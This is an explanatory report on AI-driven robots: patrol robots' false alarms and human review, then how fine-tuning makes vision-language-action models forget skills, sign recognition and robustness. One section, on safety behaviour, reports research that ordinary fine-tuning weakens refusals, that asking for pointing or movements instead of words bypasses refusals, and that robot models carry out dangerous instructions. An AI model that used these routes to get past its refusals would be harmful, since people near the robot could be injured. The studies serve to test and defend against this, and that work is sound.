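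Officers would have more false alarms to check as the number of robots grows. South Korea's police plan to put at least one patrol robot in each of 262 police stations and 18 regional headquarters in 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *경찰, 내년 일선 경찰서마다 순찰로봇 보급* (2026). If each site had one robot and the same invented rates applied, officers would have to check about 5,600 false alarms a night at 1%, or 16,800 at 3%.

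Having a second robot check every alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only two of the 200 false alarms would remain and about 29% of alarms would be real. The detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%, because both robots would have to recognise the incident. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a coat on a railing may look like an intruder to both. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023) found that when detection is noisy, robots suppress false alarms better if they communicate only moderately.

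### Robots observe, people decide

Companies usually respond to these errors by leaving the decision to a person. An opinion article in Observer describes this as a shared principle from Dubai to New York. A wheeled security robot had its first public trial at a large bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur on 19 June 2026. It flags unattended bags, smoking, overcrowding and people lying on the floor. A controller assesses each alert and can send a guard or speak through the robot, according to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal*.

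Undaunted gives people a larger role. At one Atlanta complex, a remote team checks alerts from the building's cameras and sends out a robot dog if something seems suspicious (FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments*). Operators steer the robots and talk to people through them. The company's founder, Bryan Dinner, told WSB-TV that residents like the service because humans control it, not AI (*Robot security helps catch break-in suspect at Atlanta apartments*). But AI does help flag suspicious activity, according to iDNES.cz's *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti*.

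A person who checks alerts can stop a false alarm from leading to a confrontation or a call to the police, but can't respond to an event the robot fails to flag. If the Kuala Lumpur robot classes a collapsed passenger as asleep, the controller receives no alert to assess, so not raising an alarm is in practice the robot's decision. Undaunted's operators are more likely to notice a missed event because they can watch the cameras themselves, if they have time.

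The weak point of human review is the time it takes. At the 3% rate in the example, ten robots would require 20 hours of checking every night. Operators with that workload will probably look at each alert more briefly or start dismissing familiar ones. Undaunted had 60 robots when FOX 5 Atlanta reported on it earlier in 2026 and 134 by late October, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). The attention each robot gets depends on whether the number of operators grew as fast, but the news reports do not give that number.

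Fewer alarms bring the opposite danger, that people will trust the robot too much. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), 30 participants rated a patrol robot with and without hazard detection. Ratings of operational confidence were 23.3% higher with detection on. The detector was right in 114 of 125 trials, so some extra confidence was reasonable, but a guard who stops walking the car park because the robot does it can't catch its mistakes there. At one Atlanta complex, two robots replaced two or three guards who had worked nights and weekends.

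Human control also depends on the connection. At Changdeok Palace, communication faults on parts of the route interrupted the live video that an operator needs to judge a scene. The robot also couldn't cross thresholds higher than 5 centimetres, which made some buildings hard to inspect. A route with gaps in coverage needs a guard.

People also make mistakes. After a car break-in on 22 May, Atlanta police confirmed a suspect's identity with an Undaunted operator and arrested a 15-year-old. Nothing in WSB-TV's report suggests that the identification was wrong, but if it had been, a human operator's involvement would have made the error more convincing.

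### Few incidents and fewer error rates

The best-known accidents involved robots made by Knightscope, a California company. In July 2016, one knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Stanford and ran over his foot, according to his parents. Knightscope said the boy ran into the robot. A year later, another drove into a fountain in Washington. Neither accident involved a false alarm. A patrol robot can injure someone even when its detection software works perfectly, so it needs a safety function that stops it near people, whatever the control room decides.

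False accusations and missed emergencies are harder to find in the public record. A wrongly suspected resident may never learn that a robot raised the alert, and a missed emergency becomes known only if someone else discovers it, so the shortage of reports is weak evidence that these errors are rare.

Dinner says that after the robots arrived at one complex, burglaries stopped, vehicle thefts fell by 75% and car break-ins fell by 65%. Such reductions would matter to residents, but the figures come from the seller, include no comparison complex, and measure deterrence more than detection. A visible robot could scare off thieves even if its software recognised nothing. Boston Dynamics' *intro to robotic perimeter security* reports more than 70,000 miles of patrols by its Spot robots. This is useful evidence that the robots can keep walking on patrol, but the document gives no count of false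 alarms or missed events.

Research on inspection robots is more precise, partly because the task has a correct answer. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a Spot robot that reads pressure gauges and sorts its attempts into successes, known kinds of failure and anomalies. Engineers can check the robot's reading against the gauge, whereas two guards may disagree about whether a man waiting beside a parked car is suspicious, and they have no instrument to check.

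The Korean palace trials could provide a rare comparison between sites. After two months at Changdeok Palace, the heritage authority moved on to Deoksu Palace and a group of royal tombs, using a four-wheeled robot on the flat palace grounds and a two-legged one on the slopes (Kang, in *AI patrol robots to guard Deoksu Palace, royal tombs in expanded trial*). Matching the robot to the terrain is sensible, but it means that a difference in false alarms could come from either the robot or the site. Swapping the robots for a few nights, where the terrain allows, would help separate the two effects.

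More trials are coming in Gangnam, the Seoul district that includes Tower Palace. *Robots patrol parks, serve meals in Seoul's wealthy Gangnam District* (Lee, 2026) reports that they will finish between December 2026 and April 2027, and that officials will report faults and user feedback to the robot companies. If the district also published the numbers of patrols, alarms and confirmed events, building managers could check the companies' claims against them before buying a robot.

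## What a robot model forgets when it is fine-tuned

The teams at Siemens and in the shops tested their robots mainly on the jobs they had trained them for, so their results show little about what the models lost in fine-tuning. Garg, Xing and colleagues looked for that loss in an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of picking objects up, and the resulting policy had a 0% success rate when it had to pick something up and then place it in a container.

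### Picking without placing

The robot was ALOHA, a two-armed research machine. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 usually reached for the right object but never grasped it, probably because the grippers and the overhead camera differed slightly from those in its training data. The team then recorded 30 demonstrations, 2.2 minutes in all, in which a person controlled the robot to pick up a red or a green cube. After fine-tuning on these, π0.5 picked up the right cube in 65% of attempts.

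The 0% score for placing doesn't show forgetting, because the model also scored 0% before fine-tuning. It couldn't grasp anything, so it had nothing to place. A better measure is how often the arm moved towards the right container after a grasp attempt. This fell from 25% (five of 20 attempts) to 0%, but in a similar task with laundry and a basket it rose from 30% to 50%. The trials on the physical robot are therefore only modest evidence of forgetting.

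The simulated trials are much stronger evidence. In these trials, Garg and colleagues trained π0.5 on ten tasks, such as hammering a block and opening a microwave, until it succeeded in 90.8% of attempts. They then fine-tuned it to stack two blocks. It reached a 93% success rate at stacking, but its average success rate on the ten earlier tasks fell to 16.6%, and it never succeeded at six of them. The simulated robot and its cameras stayed the same, so the fine-tuning alone caused the drop.

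The physical robot also became worse at following instructions. When all 30 demonstrations were of the green cube, it reached for the right object in 40% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, compared with 70% before fine-tuning. When both cubes were in every scene and the demonstrations were divided between them, the figure was 50%. If every demonstration has the same instruction, a policy can imitate them perfectly without using the instruction. In a factory cell with a single job, nobody would notice the problem until someone gave the robot a different instruction.

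### Practising with the model's own attempts

Mixing in old training data is the usual remedy for forgetting, but companies that release robot models seldom release all the data used to train them. To work around this, Garg and colleagues had the original π0.5 attempt pick-and-place tasks on the target robot and recorded what it did. They then fine-tuned the model on equal parts of these recordings and the human demonstrations.

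| Success rate | Before fine-tuning | Human demonstrations only | With the model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0% | 65% | 90% |
| Moving to the right container | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Ten earlier tasks (simulated) | 90.8% | 16.6% | 70.6% |

None of the grasps succeeded in the model's own pick-and-place attempts, which were recorded and used for training. But the arm usually went to the right object and then to the right container, so the policy could learn the sequence from these attempts and the grasp from the human demonstrations.

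Recording human demonstrations of every task worked slightly better on those tasks, with 65% success at picking and placing, but it made the robot forget more of everything else. The team asked both policies to push objects and to pour or turn them over, which neither set of recordings covered. Six raters, who did not know which policy they were watching, judged that the robot attempted the requested push in 82% of cases after practising with its own attempts, but in only 38% after training on human demonstrations alone. The policy trained only on demonstrations picked the object up instead in 43% of cases.

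This kind of rehearsal also preserves the old model's faults. The team had to discard recordings of unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of the basket. No recording showed what to do after successfully placing an object, so the robot sometimes picked it up again. In simulation, rehearsal also lowered the success rate with unfamiliar objects from 57% to 44.5%.

### Lost recognition of signs

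A robot model can also lose knowledge from the vision-language model it was built on. To measure this, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, told OpenVLA to put a carrot on one of several boards in simulation. The instruction named the picture on the board, such as a yield sign or an arrow pointing left. Prismatic, the vision-language model underlying OpenVLA, can't move a robot, so they asked it whether the board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

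| Picture on the board | Parent model | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% |
| Public-information sign | 62% | 24% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% |

The two models were tested differently, so the size of each drop is only approximate. But OpenVLA could evidently carry the carrot to the right board when the board was identified by colour, so clumsiness doesn't explain its failures with signs. If there were three boards, as the question suggests, choosing one at random would succeed 33% of the time, and OpenVLA did no better than that with signs, arrows and weather symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it is useful for controlling a robot and appears throughout robot data, while most of the symbols do not.

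In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it doesn't measure how much the model could still recognise. A robot policy built on the same model still succeeded in 55.2% of attempts at four simulated tasks, close to the 57.1% for π0.5, so it must have been able to locate at least some objects.

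Both comparisons measure what happens when developers turn a vision-language model into a robot model, before a customer receives it, so neither isolates the effect of fine-tuning for a workplace. Kachaev and colleagues also examined later fine-tuning, by training a simple classifier to recognise everyday objects from OpenVLA's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy was 79.9% for the released model and 77.5% after the model was fine-tuned on 1,400 demonstrations. A factory may therefore receive a model that has already lost most of its knowledge of signs, and the factory's own fine-tuning may remove a little more.

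This could matter wherever only a sign distinguishes two places that look alike. A robot that has to put a bottle of acid in the cabinet marked "corrosive" may go by colour and choose the yellow cabinet for flammable liquids. That example is an inference from the carrot tests, which did not involve real hazards. Many jobs don't require a robot to read signs, and the bag-packing robot at Siemens could do without them. Where signs do matter, a separate vision-language model could read them and mark the right place in the camera image, as one did for the empty shelf space in the chips study.

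### How new training overwrites old knowledge

Each training step uses a gradient to adjust the model's weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current examples. If those examples contain no traffic signs, the loss doesn't increase when the network stops telling one sign from another. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves a grasp can also make the network worse at telling two signs apart. Kachaev and colleagues found a similar effect with everyday objects. Prismatic's internal representations of cups, bottles and knives formed separate clusters, while OpenVLA's overlapped heavily.

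The damage depends on which weights change. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation for the increase in the loss on old tasks:

L_old(θ + Δ) − L_old(θ) ≈ ½ Σᵢ fᵢ Δᵢ²

Here Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and fᵢ measures how sensitive the old tasks are to that weight. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by 0.1 each, and their sensitivities are 100 and 1. The first change adds 0.5 to the loss on the old tasks, and the second adds only 0.005. Ordinary fine-tuning does not use f, so it does not limit the first change any more than the second.

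Mixing in old data makes the training loss rise when an old ability fades. This worked for Garg and colleagues, whose old and new data were both robot movements, but it has been less reliable for preserving general knowledge. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal parts robot data and ordinary questions about pictures, its scores on general visual tests still fell steeply. They instead keep a frozen copy of the original model and let a second copy draw on it while learning to move, though the robot then has to run both. Success on the four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to about 65%. A single model with twice as many parameters reached only 56.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

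LoRA, which trains small added matrices, offers some protection but often not enough. In the block-stacking experiment, the model scored 28.0% on the ten earlier tasks after LoRA, compared with 16.6% after full fine-tuning. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actions as Language* that LoRA works well only if the new data resemble the model's earlier training data. They therefore rewrote robot movements as text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", and used LoRA to train Gemma 3 on that text. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept more than 85% of Gemma 3's performance on tests of visual understanding. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, it scored 64.9%, compared with 68.9% for Gemma 3. OpenVLA scored 0% on the same test, and π0.5 scored 10%, even though its developers had mixed general data into its training.

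A version trained with LoRA on arbitrary symbols instead of words kept nearly as much knowledge but made less use of it. When told to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, it succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 60% for VLM2VLA. VLM2VLA's main drawback is that it takes about six seconds to produce each set of movements. It also can't rotate the gripper. These limits rule it out for the Siemens job, where the arms had to handle a moving bag and press loose parts into place.

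Anchoring keeps the usual way of producing movements and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the original processes the same images and words as the model being trained. If one of the frozen copy's internal values is 0.8 and the corresponding value in the model being trained is 0.5, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The method averages these penalties over all layers and adds the result to the imitation loss. Another loss term trains the model to name the direction of each movement, such as "left" or "up", so that its words and actions agree.

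Plain fine-tuning with LoRA erased 94% of the model's accuracy on a visual-reasoning test within 10,000 steps, while the anchored version kept about 65% of the original accuracy. On a physical arm trained to pick up a green mug, the plainly fine-tuned policy took the green mug in 90% of attempts when told to take the pink one. The anchored policy picked up the pink mug every time, but placed it on the plate in only 40% of attempts. Anchoring is more practical than a permanent second model because the robot doesn't have to run the frozen copy at work.

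Freezing the vision part of the network is simpler, but when Kachaev and colleagues tried it, the model succeeded in at most 5% of attempts. A penalty similar to anchoring worked better. It raised the score for colour from 69% to 82% and for shape from 40% to 48%, but left traffic signs at 28%. By then the model had lost most of its knowledge of signs, and the fine-tuning data contained too little about signs to restore it.

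### When reinforcement learning forgets little

In March 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that a robot model could learn new tasks with little forgetting, which seems to contradict all this. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on one simulated task after another without replaying any old data. In most tests, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by less than two percentage points, and sometimes it rose. In one series, average success increased from 57% to 81% on the training tasks and from 51.5% to 57.1% on tasks outside the training set.

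Their reinforcement learning is on-policy, so each update uses only attempts by the current version of the policy, not demonstrations. If a demonstrator makes a movement that the original model would choose one time in 1,000, imitation raises its probability immediately, even if this requires large changes to the rest of the network. On-policy learning can reward the movement only when the robot tries it, so the policy moves away from its old behaviour gradually.

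That alone was not enough. The team removed one part of the recipe at a time and measured how many percentage points the policy lost on earlier tasks:

| Training | Loss on earlier tasks | Success on tasks outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 40.9 points | 0% |
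| Small network instead of a large pretrained model | 11.4 points | 0% |

The small network's loss looks modest partly because it learned so little, with an average success rate of only 13%. Restricting the rank of the changes does not fully explain LoRA's benefit. With a rank limit of 512 instead of 32, the changes had about the same average rank as in full fine-tuning, yet the policy lost only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues think full fine-tuning does damage by changing a few layers far more than the rest.

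The results therefore don't conflict. Fine-tuning by imitation with LoRA caused a great deal of forgetting in this study too, and most workplaces use imitation. Sala Sisó and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their shelf-stocking robot, which then lost the ability to restock several bags in a row. But they also trained it on demonstrations and stored attempts, so their method was not on-policy.

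The method would be hard to use in a real workplace. All the tests took place in simulation, and training took around 50,000 attempts. The shelf-stocking robot needed 24 seconds for a bag of chips. At that pace, the training would take one robot about 333 hours, or a fleet of 16 about 21 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. Some attempts would break things. The model must also succeed occasionally before training starts, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, so π0.5 could not have learned to grasp on the ALOHA robot this way.

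### Whether safety behaviour is lost too

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) describe this as an established finding in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they test how to limit it. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37. Adding 150 examples of refusals, less than 1% of the data, lowered it to 1.19. Adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

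Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have no refusals to lose in fine-tuning, because they output only movements and their training data contain few examples of declining a task. The vision-language models they are built from may refuse in words, but those refusals depend on the form of the answer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five such models matched pairs of harmful requests. Depending on the subject of the request, the models refused 31 to 59 percentage points less often when they had to point at something or draw a box than when they had to answer in words. Switching a model's output from words to movements could therefore bypass a refusal even if the model had forgotten nothing.

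Some evidence suggests that robot training also weakens the knowledge behind refusals. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether an instruction had a harmful purpose. The classifiers were almost perfect on the parent models. After robot training, their scores for implied harm fell by 0.20 in one family of models and 0.27 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. π0.5 also completed tasks about equally often whether the stated purpose was harmful or not. The information may still be in the network in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Both robot models had already been fine-tuned for the simulated test tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of general robot training from that of the final fine-tuning.

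The most direct test of dangerous instructions is Chen, Gao and colleagues' *HazardArena* (2026), which pairs safe and dangerous tasks that require almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The team fine-tuned four models on safe tasks only. In simulation, as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a physical arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. The simulation results compare early and late stages of the same fine-tuning, so they don't show that the models stopped refusing instructions they once refused. The early versions could do very little, safe or dangerous, and fine-tuning gave them the skill to carry out dangerous instructions.

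Teaching the robot to refuse worked well in the same study. For every safe demonstration, Chen and colleagues added a recording in which the arm responds to a dangerous instruction by starting to move and then returning to its resting position. On the physical arm, dangerous completions fell to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. This is a serious limit for a robot near people, because handing an object to an adult and handing it to a small child may differ in only a small part of the image.

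Safety training can also erase useful skills. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT to hold still instead of completing one prohibited task. When they trained it only on holding still, it stopped doing the prohibited task but failed at every permitted one. It still completed the prohibited task almost every time when they trained it only on permitted tasks. Training on both reduced prohibited completions to 3.4% in one set of simulated tasks and 0.3% in another, while success on permitted tasks stayed above 93%. These results only weakly support the idea that ordinary fine-tuning leaves old behaviour intact, because the data for the permitted tasks came from the same simulated settings the model had already been trained on.

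Test results also depend on where in the task the test starts. Some policies trained by other methods refused to begin the prohibited task but finished it if they took over halfway through. Others stopped but dropped the bottle they were holding. A company that checks whether a safety behaviour has survived fine-tuning should therefore start some tests in the middle of the task.

There seems to be no published test of whether a robot model keeps its distance from people, or limits its force, less reliably after fine-tuning than before. The likely effect can only be inferred from the other results. Knowledge of colour survived robot training, probably because the new data kept using it, whereas six of the ten simulated tasks were forgotten when the new data left them out. Gentle handling should therefore survive fine-tuning on fragile goods, where every demonstration requires it. Keeping clear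 of people is at greater risk, because demonstrations from a closed robot cell contain nobody to avoid. A company could check this by placing a mannequin beside the robot and measuring how close the arm comes to it before and after fine-tuning.

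## What happens when objects, surroundings or wording change

Fine-tuning can also produce a skill that works only in the scene where people recorded the demonstrations. In *RAFT*, Grover, Kolobov and Shah (2026) took MolmoBot, a general-purpose model pretrained on simulated data, and trained it on 50 demonstrations of putting a toy in a bowl. They then tested it on a physical arm, first in the original scene and then with one thing changed at a time. In the table, "plain fine-tuning" means training on the demonstrations alone, and RAFT is the team's method.

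| Condition | Attempts per policy | Plain fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 30 | 60% | 63% |
| Toy in a new colour | 24 | 33% | 83% |
| Extra objects on the table | 24 | 25% | 75% |
| Different tabletop | 20 | 25% | 65% |

Across the three changed conditions, plain fine-tuning succeeded in 19 of 68 attempts (28%) and RAFT in 51 (75%). The 95% confidence intervals are 19–40% and 64–84%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But in the original scene the two policies differed by only one success, so a company that tested them only there would have had no reason to prefer either. RAFT scored higher in the changed scenes than in the original one, possibly by chance or because some toys are easier to grasp than others.

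### Training on the scene before the movement

RAFT (reasoning-aligned fine-tuning) has two stages. In the first, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotates images from the demonstrations. If the task is to put a mug in a bowl, it writes a one-sentence plan, draws boxes around both objects, and marks where to grip the mug, where to let go, and the path between those points. On an image scaled to 1,000 by 1,000, the mug's box might run from (310, 600) to (380, 740), with the grip at (340, 670).

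The model then learns to produce these annotations as text. Training minimises

L(φ) = −E[ Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | s, T, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁) ]

Here s stands for the robot's observations, T for the instruction and rⱼ for the j-th piece of the annotation. This stage trains only φ, a set of small LoRA matrices added to the vision encoder and the language model. In the second stage, the team freezes these matrices and the vision encoder, and trains most of the remaining weights on the demonstrations. This reverses the usual role of LoRA, in which the small matrices learn the new movements.

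In simulated pick-and-place tests, RAFT beat plain fine-tuning only when the LoRA matrices were frozen in the second stage. RAFT averaged 83%, and plain fine-tuning, which uses no annotations, averaged 80%. The average fell to 74% when the LoRA matrices kept changing in the second stage, and to 63% when the model learned annotations and movements at the same time.

The simulated gain of three or four points is much smaller than the 47-point gain on the physical arm. With new lighting, new textures or a reworded instruction, the policy with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well in simulation as it had in the original scene, so RAFT had little room to improve it. Only an unfamiliar object caused a large drop, to 36%, and RAFT raised that to just 43%. MolmoBot's simulated pretraining may already have covered most of the other changes. How much RAFT helps seems to depend on the general model's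 earlier training, so a factory can't count on a 47-point gain.

The type of annotation matters too. Boxes alone did not improve performance with unfamiliar objects in the pick-and-place task. In the drawer-opening task, with boxes, success under new textures rose from 15% to 28%.

Grover and colleagues also compared RAFT with two methods that limit how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. RETAIN blends the weights of the general model with those of the fine-tuned one. DeLock penalises changes to the vision encoder and strengthens the influence of the instruction while the robot works. The comparison used π0.5 on YAM, a two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations of opening a hinged box, picking up an object and putting it inside. Across the original scene and four changed ones, the robot completed an average of 70% of attempts with RAFT, 36% with DeLock, 35% with plain fine-tuning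 and 29% with RETAIN. With plain fine-tuning, it usually opened the box but failed to put the object in.

### Learning from failed attempts

RAFT still imitates only successful demonstrations. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on the model's own failures as well. They ran their changed-condition tests in simulation, with 75 attempts at each task.

| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With corrections and steering |
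|---|---|---|---|
| Standing an unfamiliar cylinder upright | 15% | 53% | 63% |
| Stacking cubes in a cluttered scene | 16% | 41% | 48% |
| Putting unfamiliar fruit in a bowl | 11% | 55% | 64% |

The team produced the corrected failures by running a policy trained on successes, collecting its failed attempts, and using a motion planner to find a way to complete the task. Adding 1,000 of these corrections to 1,500 successful recordings produced most of the improvement. But the corrections also gave the model two thirds more training data, and the comparison doesn't show how much 1,000 more ordinary successes would have helped. A motion planner needs the location of everything, which a simulator can provide exactly. In a shop, people would probably have to demonstrate the corrections.

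The last column adds a method that the team calls adaptive failure-informed learning, or AFIL. It gives the model a second action head, which learns to imitate 1,500 uncorrected failures. Both heads make a prediction at each step from random noise to a finished movement, and the program subtracts part of the failure head's prediction from the other one:

ε* = ε_s − λε_f, where λ = α(1 − cos(ε_s, ε_f))

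Here ε_s and ε_f are the predictions of the success and failure heads, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. With α = 1, if the success head predicts (1, 0) and the failure head predicts (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, so λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.84, −0.12), a slight turn away from the failure. If the two predictions were identical, λ would be zero and the success prediction would stay the same. This is useful early in an attempt, when the arm reaches for the object in much the same way whether or not it will later drop it.

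Steering also worked without the corrections. In a task with familiar objects, it raised success at standing a peg upright from 71% to 81%. Zheng and colleagues tested one trained model on a physical ViperX arm, making 50 attempts to pick up a yellow cube with steering on and 50 with it off. The arm succeeded in 92% of attempts with steering and 50% without. From one of the five starting positions, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts with steering and none of ten without. The comparison is clean because the model's weights were the same, but only the cube's position varied, so the test didn't cover new objects or clutter on a physical robot.

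### High scores from memorised positions

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which Qwen-VLA scored so highly, tests models on the same 40 tasks they train on, with objects starting in almost the same places each time. If a bottle of salad dressing always stands within a few centimetres of one spot, a policy can learn to move to that spot and close the gripper. This movement matches the demonstrations and works in the test, so the policy can have a low imitation loss and a high score without having learned to find the bottle.

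*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two possibilities by changing one thing at a time. The ranges cover LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–99% | 93–98% |
| Objects' colour, texture or size | 81–98% | 92–98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 96–98% | 93–97% |
| Surroundings | 0–98% | 46–73% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 8–38% |
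| The task itself | 0% | 0–1% |

The averages for π0.5 hide an even sharper division between individual tasks. In one group of ten tasks, its success rate averaged 20% after the objects were moved. It succeeded at two of those tasks in at least 90% of attempts and at the other eight in 12% or less. An engineer who tested only one of the two could have concluded that moving objects was not a problem.

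The good results for rewording are also misleading, because a policy that ignores the instruction will pass any test that only rephrases it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements and still put the salad dressing in the basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. It also found that when models were asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, they tended to pick up the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

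When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing text to the instruction in *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.4% of its normal level. With the other language changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors, it kept about 65% of its normal success. Several other models kept more than 60% with the competing text, so only some models have this weakness, and a buyer can test for it.

Training on more varied data recovers some of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 simulated recordings with different layouts, cameras and lighting. Its overall score under changed conditions rose from 68% to 80%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%. But the same software generated the training and test scenes, so these results only show gains on kinds of change the developers had anticipated. Changes also reduce performance more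 in combination than their separate effects would predict, and a new workplace usually brings several at once.

### Cameras, starting poses and new robot bodies

In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose lowered success rates more than changing the lights or the background. π0 succeeded in 94% of the unchanged tasks, but in only 14% with a different camera view and 6% with a different starting pose. A camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the hand and keeps a similar view of the object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56% of tasks under changes to the main camera, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 10%.

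These weaknesses have shrunk since 2025. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses each movement relative to the scene it observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. In room coordinates, the same reach towards a cup has different numbers whenever the arm starts somewhere else, so a model has to learn each version separately. The scene-relative model reached 70% with changed cameras and 66% with changed starting poses.

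Other physical faults still sharply reduce current models' success rates. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues tested seven models against 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated attempts. Average success fell from 97% to 63% for π0.5 and from 95% to 57% for GR00T N1.7. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, followed by errors in the robot's measurement of its own hand position. The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its type. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur but only 0.5% under strong blur. A model that passes a test with a slightly shaky camera may therefore fail almost every time when the shaking gets worse.

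A new robot body changes the camera view, the starting pose and the joint readings together, but a modest number of recordings can be enough to adapt a model to one simple job. Grover and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for the two-armed YAM, and Zheng and colleagues used 50 successful or corrected recordings and 50 failures for the ViperX. Neither study repeated its task on a robot that π0.5 already controlled well, so it is unknown how much harder the new body made the task. The training method also matters, since plain fine-tuning on the YAM had half RAFT's success rate with the same 100 demonstrations.

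### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The most hopeful evidence comes from a test that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, designed and ran itself. On 17 September 2026 the company published results for Helix 2.5, a model it had tried in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without collecting any training data there. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that it completed the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) and that the grading was blind.

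Market Business News reports that the robot had been trained on each task elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were unfamiliar. The trial therefore directly tested whether a skill still works in a new place. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring in advance, used one unchanged version of the model per task in all 30 homes and gave no partial credit. Putting 12 of 13 toys in the basket counted as a failure.

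Figure attributes the result to Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. A second policy with the same design and task training, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9% of attempts (8.3% according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*). The comparison isolates the effect of the videos well, but because the second policy started from random weights, it only measures the benefit of pretraining on Index over no pretraining. It doesn't show whether Index works better than the robot data used to train π0.5 or GR00T.

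Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and matched Helix 02's single-site success rate across 30 unfamiliar sites. For these three chores, broad pretraining apparently substituted for local recordings.

Few workplaces could reproduce that pretraining. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company built its own phone app to collect recordings because the data it could buy lacked the volume, variety and quality it needed. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Physical Intelligence notes about its own experiments with human video that such data brings a domain gap, since people and robots look and move differently. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist interviewed by Béchard estimates that each step towards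 generalisation takes about ten times as much data. A customer will therefore depend on the supplier for varied data, and will need to know whether the supplier's recordings include anything like the customer's workplace, because homes in one region of California are weak evidence about how a robot will perform in a cold store or a pharmacy.

### Stopping, missing and taking the wrong thing

Suppose a pharmacy robot has to fetch a medicine that someone has moved along the shelf. It could stop and report the bottle missing, which causes a delay of a few minutes. It could close its gripper on empty air, which usually has no worse effect. Or it could deliver whatever bottle now stands in the old place. All three lower the success rate equally, although only the last could poison a patient.

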